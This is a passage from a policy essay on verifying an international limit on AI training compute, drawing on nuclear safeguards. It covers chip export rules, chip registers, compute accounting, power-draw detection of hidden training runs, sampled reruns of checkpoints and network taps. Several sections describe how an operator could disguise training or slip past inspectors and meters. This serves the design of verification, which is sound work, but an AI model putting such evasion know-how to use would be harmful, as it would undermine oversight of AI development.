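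A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with this remote use. According to BIS (2026), its purpose is to stop companies from getting around the restrictions on chip exports by using data centres in other countries. Exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100 that is about 1,000 × 16, or 16,000, so the limit corresponds to

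12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 750 H100s would take nearly 11 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about 39 days for one of 10²⁴, the size at which the draft treaty's ban begins. The limit also applies to linked data centres taken together, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing a customer's work among them.

Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue serving them. The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Many US-owned users are exempt from this requirement. To apply the rule consistently, officials would need a register that listed customers as well as owners. For now, it depends largely on what exporters know about their customers.

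Congress may soon require some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require security mechanisms on advanced chips sent abroad. These could be location signals, statements by companies or inspections, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips. Inspections would suit data centres that have no outside network connection and so can't answer a signal.

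Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the March 2026 text calls only for "periodic" audits or inventories. If a company knows when the auditors will come, it can bring missing chips back for the day. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are. The criticism of the wording is fair, though the Commerce Department could still make the visits unpredictable.

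Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach the bill and two others to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed, but Congress had not yet passed the package. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines from ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron.

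Estimates of smuggling are uncertain and predate the rules they have inspired. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, gives figures of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and more than $1 billion worth in three months of 2025. At the treaty drafters' price of about $31,000 per H100, $1 billion would buy about 32,000 chips, or somewhat fewer at black-market prices. Three months of smuggling could therefore supply roughly enough chips to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the next three months.

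The 140,000 chips are only 0.7 per cent of 20.2 million, which would be a good margin of error for a plutonium plant, but they are enough to fill more than four clusters of 30,000. As at Rokkasho, a small percentage of a very large total can be several times the quantity that matters. Plutonium accounting can't get much more accurate, but chip accounting can, because a complete register would list every missing chip by number.

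### Chips made in China

The most obvious objection to counting chips at a chokepoint is that China is building its own supply. The Center for AI Safety estimates that Huawei makes 200,000 AI chips a year, about 1 per cent of the world's stock, but that figure is old and output may have grown considerably since. A register that began at TSMC's packaging lines would miss all of these chips.

Chips that China makes for itself are a serious problem for export controls, because the United States can't withhold them. They are a less serious problem for a treaty that China has joined. Chinese factories would be additional strategic points, where inspectors could count finished chips as they would in Taiwan. Chinese manufacturers also depend on some foreign machines. Faisal reports that ASML expects to get about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue from China, and the MATCH Act's restrictions on servicing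 would have little effect if Chinese factories could do without that servicing.

But the count would become less independent. In the small ledger, the missing servers could be detected because the sender and the receiver reported different numbers. If one state controlled the packaging plant, the assembler and the data centre, it could have all three report the same false number. Inspectors would then need to be present at the packaging line, and perhaps compare its output with deliveries of wafers and memory. China could reasonably demand the same access to American factories and to the American companies that design chips made in Taiwan.

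Scher and colleagues want an agreement soon, partly because they expect the supply-chain bottlenecks to loosen with time, which would leave the parties with more factories to cover. Their proposed treaty would keep export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, so that states outside the agreement could not build up an unmonitored supply.

Current American export controls differ from nuclear safeguards in a more basic way, because they restrict China's access to chips without its agreement. China gains nothing by helping to enforce them and has good reason to let its companies evade them. A state without nuclear weapons that accepts safeguards has joined a treaty that recognises its right to civil nuclear energy, and it keeps the accounts that inspectors check. Present levels of smuggling are therefore a poor guide to how well a chip register would work under an agreement. If Chinese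 companies could buy declared chips legally, they would have much less reason to smuggle them, although a government planning to break the agreement would still want undeclared chips.

Experience with Nvidia's tool can show whether location checks work technically, but not whether China would accept them. An American company runs the tool and American officials audit the results. A Chinese data centre probably wouldn't agree to report to them, so an agreement would need trusted servers and a register under joint or international control.

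*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests letting buyers import chips if they agree to location checks, an approach that falls between denial and consent. BIS has already made one kind of export authorisation depend on the applicant's ability to show that chips have stayed in the intended country. Such conditions resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule that members may supply nuclear material to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards. But the proposal excludes adversaries such as China and Russia because they might defeat the security measures. An agreement to limit AI would need China's consent most of all.

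## Metering a data centre and balancing its compute account

A register can show how many chips a site has, and inspectors can count them exactly, but they can only estimate how much work the chips did. A careless estimate can be off by far more than a measurement of plutonium. The fourth premise of the case for transfer requires the error in the estimate to be small compared with the run that the parties want to rule out.

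Baker and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" to mean comparing the compute a site used with the compute its declared work explains. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues had used the term more narrowly, for a cloud company's estimate of how much compute a customer had consumed on a particular cluster. That estimate is only one side of the account, since it isn't compared with declared work. Scher and Thiergart describe the two-sided version, in which the site keeps a register of what its chips do, inspectors check the register, and the site then shows that it has too few chip-hours left for a violation.

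### How exact the account has to be

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and trains declared models for 90 days at 40 per cent of that peak. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the site performs

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If the declared work accounts for 95 per cent of this, the remaining 5 per cent is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is the output of 5,000 chips over the whole period, or of the entire site for four and a half days. It exceeds the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk, so an account that is 95 per cent complete could still miss the training of such a model.

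The rule of 3.29 standard deviations from the nuclear accounts also gives the largest acceptable standard deviation for a compute account over the 90 days.

| Smallest run to detect | Share of the work at 100,000 chips | Tolerable error, 100,000 chips | Tolerable error, 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32% | 9.8% | 2% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.2% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.32% | 0.1% | 0.02% |

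An annual balance at Rokkasho has an error of about 1 per cent, but detecting the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium would require an error of 0.03 per cent. With the same 1 per cent error, inspectors at the smaller data centre could just detect a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would be much easier to verify. But to verify the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP at the larger site, inspectors would need an error slightly below the 0.03 per cent that Rokkasho cannot achieve.

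So the fourth premise depends heavily on the limit and the size of the site. The limit is negotiable, so the parties could raise it until the available meters could verify it, but they might then permit runs that worry them.

Drawing up the account every week would help detect a fast run. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP completed in one week would be about 40 per cent of that week's work. If the operator spread it evenly over the 90 days, it would be 3.2 per cent of each weekly account. Adding up the 13 weekly accounts would not remove a systematic error, such as a wrong assumption about how efficiently the chips run.

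Developers who report their compute under the EU's AI Act can be much less exact. According to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, the Commission accepts estimates within a 30 per cent margin of error. For the site above, 30 per cent is more than 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is precise enough to give regulators the rough size of a run the developer has declared, but not to find one the developer left out.

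### Model operations and hardware operations

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves. A chip reaches its peak only when its arithmetic units always have numbers to work on, but they often wait for data from memory or other chips. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Two sites running the same chips for the same hours can therefore do very different amounts of work.

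Engineers also count operations in two ways. Model FLOP are the operations that the model's design requires, each counted once. Hardware FLOP are all the operations that the chips perform, including repeats. Repeats are common in training, where each batch of data passes forward through the model to produce predictions and a backward pass then calculates how to adjust the model. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and recalculating them can be faster than fetching them from memory.

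The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so a training step takes about three times the model FLOP of a forward pass. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, the hardware FLOP rises to about four times. A site with 40 per cent model utilisation would then have about 53 per cent hardware utilisation. Inference has no backward pass, so its model and hardware utilisation are normally the same.

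Physical measurements relate to what the hardware did, while a declaration usually describes a model. The EU Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* gives two ways to estimate training compute. The hardware-based method multiplies chips, time, peak speed and utilisation, as above. The parameter-based method starts from the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. For a standard design, training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each piece of text, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 52 trillion pieces of text would therefore take about 3.1 × 10²⁶ model FLOP, which would account for the whole output of the example site.

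### Three ways to balance the account

Baker and colleagues describe three methods. The simplest assumes that the operator used its chips efficiently. Inspectors count the hours for which the chips were active and compare them with

chip-hours explained = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

Each chip in the example can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour. At 40 per cent utilisation, the declared work would take 216 million chip-hours, exactly what 100,000 chips provide in 90 days.

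The weak point is the assumed utilisation. Suppose that inspectors assume 40 per cent, but the operator has better software and achieves 45 per cent. The declared work then takes only 192 million chip-hours. The operator could use the other 24 million for 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of undeclared work, and the account would still balance.

To prevent this, Baker and colleagues want inspectors to set the assumed utilisation high. But if inspectors assume 45 per cent and an honest operator achieves 40, the same 24 million chip-hours, 11 per cent of the total, will appear missing. Even an assumption of 42 per cent, an error of two percentage points, would leave nearly 5 per cent unexplained, which is enough to produce the gap in the example.

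Inspectors could reduce these false alarms by basing the utilisation they assume on what similar clusters have achieved. They could also help slower operators reach that figure and, if necessary, compensate them. This help would transfer technology to a possible rival, but the gain would be limited because developers already commonly achieve around 50 per cent utilisation in training. Some operators also have good reasons for low utilisation. For instance, a service may have to give up some efficiency to answer its users quickly.

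The second method estimates operations from electricity:

hardware FLOP used = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt

Here P is the power in watts at time t, and e is the number of operations the chips perform per joule of energy. Inspectors compare the result with

hardware FLOP explained = declared model FLOP × (hardware FLOP ÷ model FLOP)

This time the cautious choice is a low ratio, and the lowest is 1, which assumes no repeats. An honest developer who repeats the forward pass has a ratio of 4 to 3, so assuming 1 would make a quarter of its operations look undeclared. The agreement could forbid repeats, but Baker and colleagues expect this to make training substantially less efficient. The method suits inference better because its ratio is already 1.

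For training, inspectors can't demand the cautious version of both methods at once. Developers repeat operations to save time, so an operator who avoids repeats will usually have a lower model utilisation than the first method assumes.

The third method looks for physical signatures, such as the way power draw or data traffic varies over time:

chip-hours explained = chip-hours whose signature matches the declared work

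This avoids the utilisation problem, but inspectors need to know what pattern each kind of declared work produces. They could run the work themselves on similar hardware that they trust, or calculate the pattern. An honest operator may cause a false alarm by installing new software that changes the pattern. A matching pattern shows only that the chips behaved as they would if they were doing the declared work. Baker and colleagues suggest combining this method with the first, since a software change that raises utilisation above the assumed figure might also produce an unexpected pattern.

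All three methods assume that the declared work took place. Inspectors would confirm this mainly through recomputation, running a sample of the work again.

### Why a power meter does not count operations

Electricity looks like the obvious thing to measure, because every operation uses some and the meter can sit outside the operator's equipment. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how much it reveals. They start from a simple equation:

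P = r × F + P₀

A chip draws power P = rF + P₀, where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P₀ is the power for everything else, such as leakage and cooling. If r and P₀ were constant, inspectors could read P from the meter and calculate F.

On an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, r varied widely. Kimpson and colleagues measured 60 combinations of number format, data location and input values. The energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule), a factor of about 25. Most of the variation came from the number format, because multiplying shorter, less precise numbers takes less energy. But even within a single 16-bit format, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because of the values being multiplied. One kilowatt-hour could therefore power anywhere from 1.6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.3 ×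 10¹⁸ operations in that format.

They then calculated how much undeclared work the total energy could fail to rule out. The answer is the smaller of two limits, each expressed as a share of what the chip could do in the declared format:

energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_min + b

time limit = (1 − h) × g

In these formulas, h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. Each declared operation uses between r_low and r_high of energy, and r_min is the least energy that any undeclared operation could use. The term b reflects uncertainty about P₀, and g is the speed of the fastest relevant number format relative to the declared one. More declared work raises the first limit because it makes the total energy harder to predict, but lowers the second because it leaves less time for undeclared work.

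With the measured values (r_min of 0.51 picojoules, b of about 0.26 and g of 2), the two limits meet at h = 0.42, where both are 1.16. In the worst case, the meter alone could not rule out an amount of undeclared work greater than the chip could do in the entire period in the declared format. This calculation is pessimistic because it gives a cheating operator every advantage at once. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues ran undeclared work equal to 41 per cent of capacity that was undetectable from the total energy. The true worst case for their chip should lie between 0.41 and 1.16.

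If inspectors can rerun the declared work and measure its energy use, the figure falls from 1.16 to 0.34. It falls to 0.071 if they can also assume that any undeclared work resembles the ordinary AI work in the study, and to 0.059 if they also know that the chip was warm and busy throughout. But rerunning the work helps this much only if inspectors know the chip's clock speed, which the operator controls and which no method ready for use can verify from outside. Without the clock speed, the figure stays at about 1.

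At the example site, the most favourable result, 5.9 per cent of peak capacity, would equal 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so inspectors could rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP but not one of 10²⁵. The figure could be worse at real sites because the experiment did not vary the clock speed, used the chip's own energy sensor instead of an external meter, and covered only one model of chip. Kimpson and colleagues leave open how to extend the calculation to many chips that share power and cooling.

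### Where to put the meters

A few standard electricity meters could cover a whole data centre, but their readings would include the power used by cooling, ordinary processors and network equipment, which inspectors would have to estimate and subtract. Measuring each chip separately would reduce the error, but Baker and colleagues note that this would take thousands of devices and perhaps changes to the design of the servers. As at Karlsruhe, greater accuracy would mean more intrusion. A meter on the power unit that feeds each server may be enough to count active chip-hours.

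Both the inspectors and the operator need to be able to trust the meters. Inspectors have to look for unmetered cables and generators, and can compare the readings with the building's cooling equipment and heat output. Tamper-evident cases and cameras would show whether anyone had interfered with a meter. The operator needs to know that the meters don't collect more information than the parties agreed. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the meters on site under supervision, as IAEA inspectors do with their instruments, and that the operator examine a random sample of them.

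The parties could also limit what some chips can do, so that inspectors would have less to measure. Scher and Thiergart find this approach especially promising. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips that answer users' questions in text send and receive much less. A cap on the data flowing in and out of each group of chips would prevent the groups from training a large model together efficiently, while still allowing inference. This would suit a site that has declared only inference, but a site with permission to train would still need a full account.

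### Recognising training by its power pattern

Inspectors may be able to tell from power draw what kind of work the chips are doing, even if they can't calculate the number of operations. In large training runs, all the chips calculate at the same time, then exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Power draw rises and falls with the cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a method to detect it in readings from a single meter for the whole site. Because the cycle speeds up and slows down, they borrowed a technique that sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers use to follow a drifting tone through noise.

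The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. That rate would still mean nearly three false alarms a day at every inference site, so a practical system would have to combine many readings. A test that did this over a whole day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent, detected at least 87 per cent of runs even when the operator used the most effective disguise tried.

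With that disguise, the developer also needed 93 per cent more compute to get an equally good model in small-scale training. If the same were true of large runs, hiding a run would make it bigger in the chip-hour account. A run that would normally take 10²⁵ FLOP would use 1.9 × 10²⁵, or about 6 per cent of the example site's work instead of 3. Inspectors could then tolerate almost twice the error in the account.

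The method looks for a regular cycle, but legitimate work can produce one too. Servers that process large batches of documents may show a similar pattern, and so may the chips' own power management. Some sites also install equipment that smooths their power draw to protect the electricity grid, and this could hide the cycle from a meter outside. Inspectors would then need a meter between that equipment and the chips. The pattern also doesn't reveal how large a training run is, so a site with permission for small runs would set off the alarm without breaking any rules.

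Two other studies measured real chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 AI models and 25 kinds of other work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The model update was the easiest part of training to recognise, because the chip then spends most of its time moving data and draws less power.

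They also tested four ways of disguising training. Their software caught at least 99 per cent of cases for three of the four, even when it had not seen the disguise before. For the fourth it caught between 48 and 88 per cent, depending on the model, until they added a rule that looked specifically for the update. The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so a hidden run would need roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours.

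Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the chips' built-in sensors instead of an external probe. The sensors report nine quantities once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, without revealing the model or its data. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, some with eight chips working together, their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent for the hardest disguised workloads.

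It wrongly identified other work as training 3.06 per cent of the time. At that rate, checking each of the example site's 12,500 eight-chip servers once while all of them were doing inference would produce about 380 false alarms. The larger problem is that an operator controls the software that reports the sensor readings, so the method would need new hardware protections before inspectors could rely on it against a state.

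### Checking for undeclared work

These methods test whether a chip is training a model. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, asked instead whether the chip is doing what its operator declared. This approach is closer to the third accounting method and needs no examples of forbidden work in advance. Inspectors record the chip's supply current while it does each kind of declared work, and software learns what those recordings have in common. The software then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different.

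In the experiment, a probe on the power supply of one H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current. The declared activity was reading users' prompts, writing answers, and sitting idle. The software examined the current in five-second windows and flagged at least 99.9 per cent of those that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five different ways.

Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when three of five successive windows looked wrong. The test recordings contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden among declared inference, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

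There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for almost all of that time and ran inference for less than half an hour. Even zero false alarms in so little inference would be statistically compatible with a true rate of about six an hour. A few windows of declared inference also looked more suspicious than some windows of hidden training, so the margin between permitted and forbidden work was thin.

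The method depends on the original recordings, which Kimpson calls the reference. If inspectors forget to record one kind of declared work, the failure may be obvious. When Kimpson left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. It is more dangerous if the operator manages to run training while inspectors are making the recordings, because the software can learn to accept it. The monitor may then miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. The trial periods that serve as baselines in nuclear plants have the same weakness.

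Inspectors therefore need to witness the recordings and make sure that the chip is running only what the operator says it is. They also need to test the monitor on known training runs. With one faulty reference, the monitor flagged only 0.17 per cent of ordinary training, which such a test would have revealed at once. The test can miss subtler faults, because ordinary training is easier to recognise than some disguised training. Recordings should also cover several days. With a reference from a single session, the monitor flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of inference on other days.

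Software that learns from examples of training may not work on someone else's chips. Kimpson tried two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's software on the new recordings. One classified every window of prompt reading as training. The other rarely made that mistake but missed one of the hidden runs entirely.

An alarm in Kimpson's system means only that the work was undeclared. Ordinary scientific computing set it off almost continuously. Inspectors would have to treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions, as IAEA inspectors do with an anomaly in a plant's accounts. This is manageable if alarms are rare, but at a large site with a separate monitor on each of 100,000 chips, one false alarm per chip per year would mean about 270 a day.

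Nobody has shown that the laboratory figures would hold for a whole site, but if they did, they would be good enough for a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. The software wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of windows when the chip was writing answers. The same share of the example site's work would be about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the limit. However, Kimpson's experiment covered one chip and one model with 168 million parameters, while a frontier model is spread over thousands of chips. The experiment did not test whether one probe could monitor several chips at once. A real operator might also serve dozens of models under changing demand, and would have to declare and record every kind of work.

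The only results for a site-wide meter come from simulation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham based their model of training on published measurements, but had to build the model of inference themselves and have not compared it with real readings. They plan to measure a real multi-chip training run with an external meter, but don't yet have the equipment. Until someone does this, it is too early to say whether the error in a whole site's compute account would be nearer to the 10 per cent acceptable for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP or the 0.1 per cent needed for a limit of 10²⁴.

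## Checking a declared training run

Meters and chip registers show how much compute a site used, but inspectors rely on the operator to declare what it was used for. An operator that used 24 million chip-hours on a forbidden run could make the account balance by declaring a harmless experiment of the same size. Inspectors therefore need to test whether the declared work took place.

IAEA inspectors check containers of plutonium by remeasuring a random sample of them. A computation is easier to recheck in one respect, because anyone with the same program, data and starting point can run it again. But the program and data are among the operator's most valuable secrets, so inspectors have to check the computation without seeing them.

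### What the operator declares

In its declaration, an operator has to commit to the details of a run before inspectors choose which parts to check. It can do this without revealing its files by sending the inspecting body a hash of each one. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula produces from a file. Changing a single number in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, so inspectors could detect it if the operator later substituted a different file.

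The most important files are the checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model during training. For the site in the previous section, where 100,000 chips train one model for 90 days, a declaration might look like this:

| Entry | In the example | What inspectors compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 serial numbers | The chip register |
| Dates | 90 days, with a time for each checkpoint | Power readings and records of network traffic |
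| Code and settings | Hashes | The code in a rerun |
| Training data | Hashes, in order of use | The data in a rerun |
| Checkpoints | 10,000 hashes, one about every 13 minutes | The results of a rerun |
| Total operations | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | The operations in the rerun parts, scaled up |

The settings include the random numbers that the program used and the way it divided the work between chips, since both affect the result.

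A site also runs thousands of smaller jobs, and the account won't balance unless the operator declares those too. The log that Dean and Larsen propose for AI companies would cover all of them. An entry for a research job would give its owner, chip type, time window, code and datasets, and any other jobs or AI agents it started. An entry for inference would give the model, the amount of text, the customer's key and whether the output later went into training.

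### A sampled check

The checkpoints divide the example run into 10,000 segments. Each segment starts from one checkpoint, processes a known batch of data and ends at the next checkpoint, so inspectors can test any segment without rerunning the others.

1. The operator hashes each checkpoint as training produces it and sends the hash to the inspecting body straight away. It cannot then rewrite the record later.

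2. Once the operator has committed to all the segments, the parties draw some of them at random. To stop either side from steering the draw, each picks a secret number and sends the other its hash. They then reveal the numbers, and the sum determines the draw.

3. The operator loads the starting checkpoint, data and code for each drawn segment into a cluster of chips that both sides trust. The cluster hashes these files and compares the hashes with those in the declaration.

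4. The cluster reruns the segment and compares the checkpoint it reaches with the one the operator declared. Chips can round numbers differently, so the parties agree in advance how large a difference they will accept.

5. The cluster reports a pass or a fail and erases everything else.

Suppose that one segment in a hundred is false. One random check has a 99 per cent chance of missing all the false segments, so for n checks

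chance of finding a false segment = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance is 63 per cent with 100 checks, 95 per cent with 299 and 99 per cent with 459. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the run, so 299 checks would also give a chance of about 95 per cent for a run with a million segments. In the example, rerunning 299 segments would take 3 per cent of the original compute, or about 3,000 chips for 90 days.

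One per cent of this run is still 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Inspectors would have to rerun about 900 segments, or 9 per cent of the run, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding false entries that add up to 10²⁴ FLOP. Shorter segments would reduce the share they have to rerun. If the operator saved a checkpoint every 78 seconds, the run would have 100,000 segments, and inspectors would have to rerun about 930 of them, or less than 1 per cent of the run, for the same chance.

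But more checkpoints need more storage. To restart training a model with a trillion parameters, the cluster typically needs the parameters and two running averages for each, which is about 12 terabytes at four bytes per number. Saving 10,000 checkpoints would take 120,000 terabytes, and 100,000 would take ten times as much. The operator could save only every tenth checkpoint and hash the rest, but the cluster would then have to repeat up to nine extra segments to reach the one in the sample.

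Inspectors may not need a very high chance of detection on each occasion. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) assumes that a cheating state wants to stay in the agreement and keep its cheating secret, so it has to pass every check. Such a state has little reason to cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by what it would lose if caught is greater than the expected gain. This reasoning doesn't apply to a state that is about to leave the agreement.

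A check can also fail when nobody has cheated. A faulty chip or a cosmic ray can change a number in memory, and the checking software may have errors. If the inspecting body treats every mismatch as a breach, false accusations could destroy the agreement, but if it accepts every excuse, the checks won't deter cheating. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system beforehand to learn which errors are common, and to agree on a series of further disclosures that ends with a finding of either malfunction or intent. A dispute of this kind at the Tokai fuel plant went on for years, though the explanation was apparently innocent.

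Rerunning segments would also improve the estimate of utilisation, which caused much of the error in the compute account. If the operator declared 13 minutes for a segment and the same chips could have done it in 12, about 8 per cent of the segment's chip-hours are unaccounted for. A small cluster can't fully reproduce the delays that occur when 100,000 chips work together, so some uncertainty would remain.

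A pass shows that the declared computation leads to the declared result. It doesn't show that the listed chips did the work on the listed dates. An operator could in principle present work done at another time or place to explain hours it used for something else. Timely commitments make this harder, but inspectors also need evidence from the data centre itself to rule it out.

### Arithmetic that does not repeat

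Step 4 assumes that repeating a computation gives the same answer, which is often not true on AI chips. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

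Chips in a training run add up huge numbers of partial results, often in whatever order the results arrive. That order changes from one run to the next, which changes the last digits of the sums. These tiny differences affect the next step of training, so the results of two honest runs of the same program gradually diverge.

A tolerance deals with this only partly. As with the alarm level for material unaccounted for (MUF), inspectors must choose between a narrow tolerance that fails honest operators and a wide one that lets some false segments pass. Short segments help, since the two runs have less time to diverge. Cankaya points out that an operator could also use the freedom a tolerance leaves in the numbers to carry hidden information out of the site.

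The better solution is to make the arithmetic repeatable. The operator uses software that always adds numbers in the same order, regardless of which arrives first, and records everything that affects this order. Of these factors, only the batch size, the number of requests the chips process together, changes from moment to moment during inference, so the log needs only one extra whole number. The cluster can use a different model of chip, provided it can reproduce the order of the additions. If the results match to the last digit, the tolerance can be zero and the cluster only has to compare two hashes.

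Repeatable software runs a little slower. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports minimal overhead from using it in training, and the American company Thinking Machines reports about 5 per cent. At the example site, a 5 per cent overhead would lose the output of 5,000 chips, which is a real loss but probably not a prohibitive one. The overhead could be higher for the largest companies, whose systems for serving customers are more complicated.

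### From logged snapshots to network taps

In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a check of this kind, called proof-of-learning. They mainly wanted to help developers prove they had trained a model rather than stolen it. The developer would keep its checkpoints and a record of the data order, and a judge would rerun selected steps. Other researchers then found ways to produce records that passed without the full training, in part by exploiting the check's tolerance for small differences between the original and rerun results.

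Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea to international agreements in 2023, starting from the chips instead of the developer's records. Each chip would occasionally log a hash of the model weights in its memory, and inspectors would collect logs from a random sample of chips. For each hash, the developer would have to disclose the training run that the weights came from, and the inspectors could then rerun parts of it. Large runs use so many chips that a small sample is enough to detect them, as it is when inspectors look for a large number of missing chips.

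Shavit's scheme depends on chips that keep accurate logs. Some Nvidia chips already have a related feature called confidential computing, which encrypts the data they process and lets them sign a statement identifying the program they are running. The report on the *AViD Workshop 2026* describes three limits of this feature. Users have to trust the company that designed the chip and manages its keys, it protects poorly against sophisticated physical attacks, and current versions generally don't suit the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

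Cankaya, who, like the treaty's drafters, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks researchers should largely give up on building a complex chip that two rival states could both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding parts or changing the layout, and that the change is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. In nuclear arms control, specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

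Cankaya proposes monitoring the network cables. An optical splitter, which has no programmable electronics, copies the light in each fibre that leaves a group of servers. A simple device called a network tap hashes the copied traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspecting body, while the operator stores the traffic itself. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator has to load the matching traffic into a closed cluster on its own premises. The cluster reruns the work that supposedly produced the traffic. If declared work accounts for all the sampled traffic, the chips are unlikely to have sent out much else.

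The tap also connects the record to a time and a place, which a rerun alone can't do. The operator receives a copy of everything the tap sends out and can recompute the hashes to check that nothing else is leaving the building.

The closed cluster doesn't need hardware that both sides trust. Each side brings its own equipment, both sets run the same check, and the results have to agree. Even a fast chip that the inspectors distrust can be useful if a simple computer they do trust gives it the inputs but not the answer the operator declared. The chip then has to do the calculation to produce a matching answer. A malicious operator or malicious inspectors could still send out a small amount of information by deliberately causing failures, so the parties would agree on how many failures are normal.

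Flow accounting works best for inference, because a few hundred chips can serve a model on their own and the text going in and out amounts to little data. In training, far more data passes between the chips, so inspectors would have to either put the boundary around the entire cluster or tap the extremely fast links inside it and record traffic only at random moments.

Taps also don't capture what happens inside the boundary, so a server might hold an undeclared program in spare memory. Cankaya suggests an optional test in which inspectors fill the memory with random data and then demand randomly chosen pieces of it within a time limit too short for the server to fetch them from elsewhere. Testing a group of servers would take tens of minutes for the working memory and hours for the drives. Guards, cameras and filters would have to prevent the operator from sending data past the taps by radio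 or through the power lines.

The proposal is a working draft, and Cankaya lists many open questions. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and to take weeks or months to install in existing data centres. Nobody has yet shown that a complete system can meet these targets and still work against a determined state.

*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group working on verification technology, and Cankaya reports that the engineering company Amodo Design is working on several of the open engineering problems. This work matters even if nobody wants an agreement yet because, as David (in Somerville) argues, these tools would allow data centres shut down by a pause on training to switch back on.

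### Proofs instead of reruns

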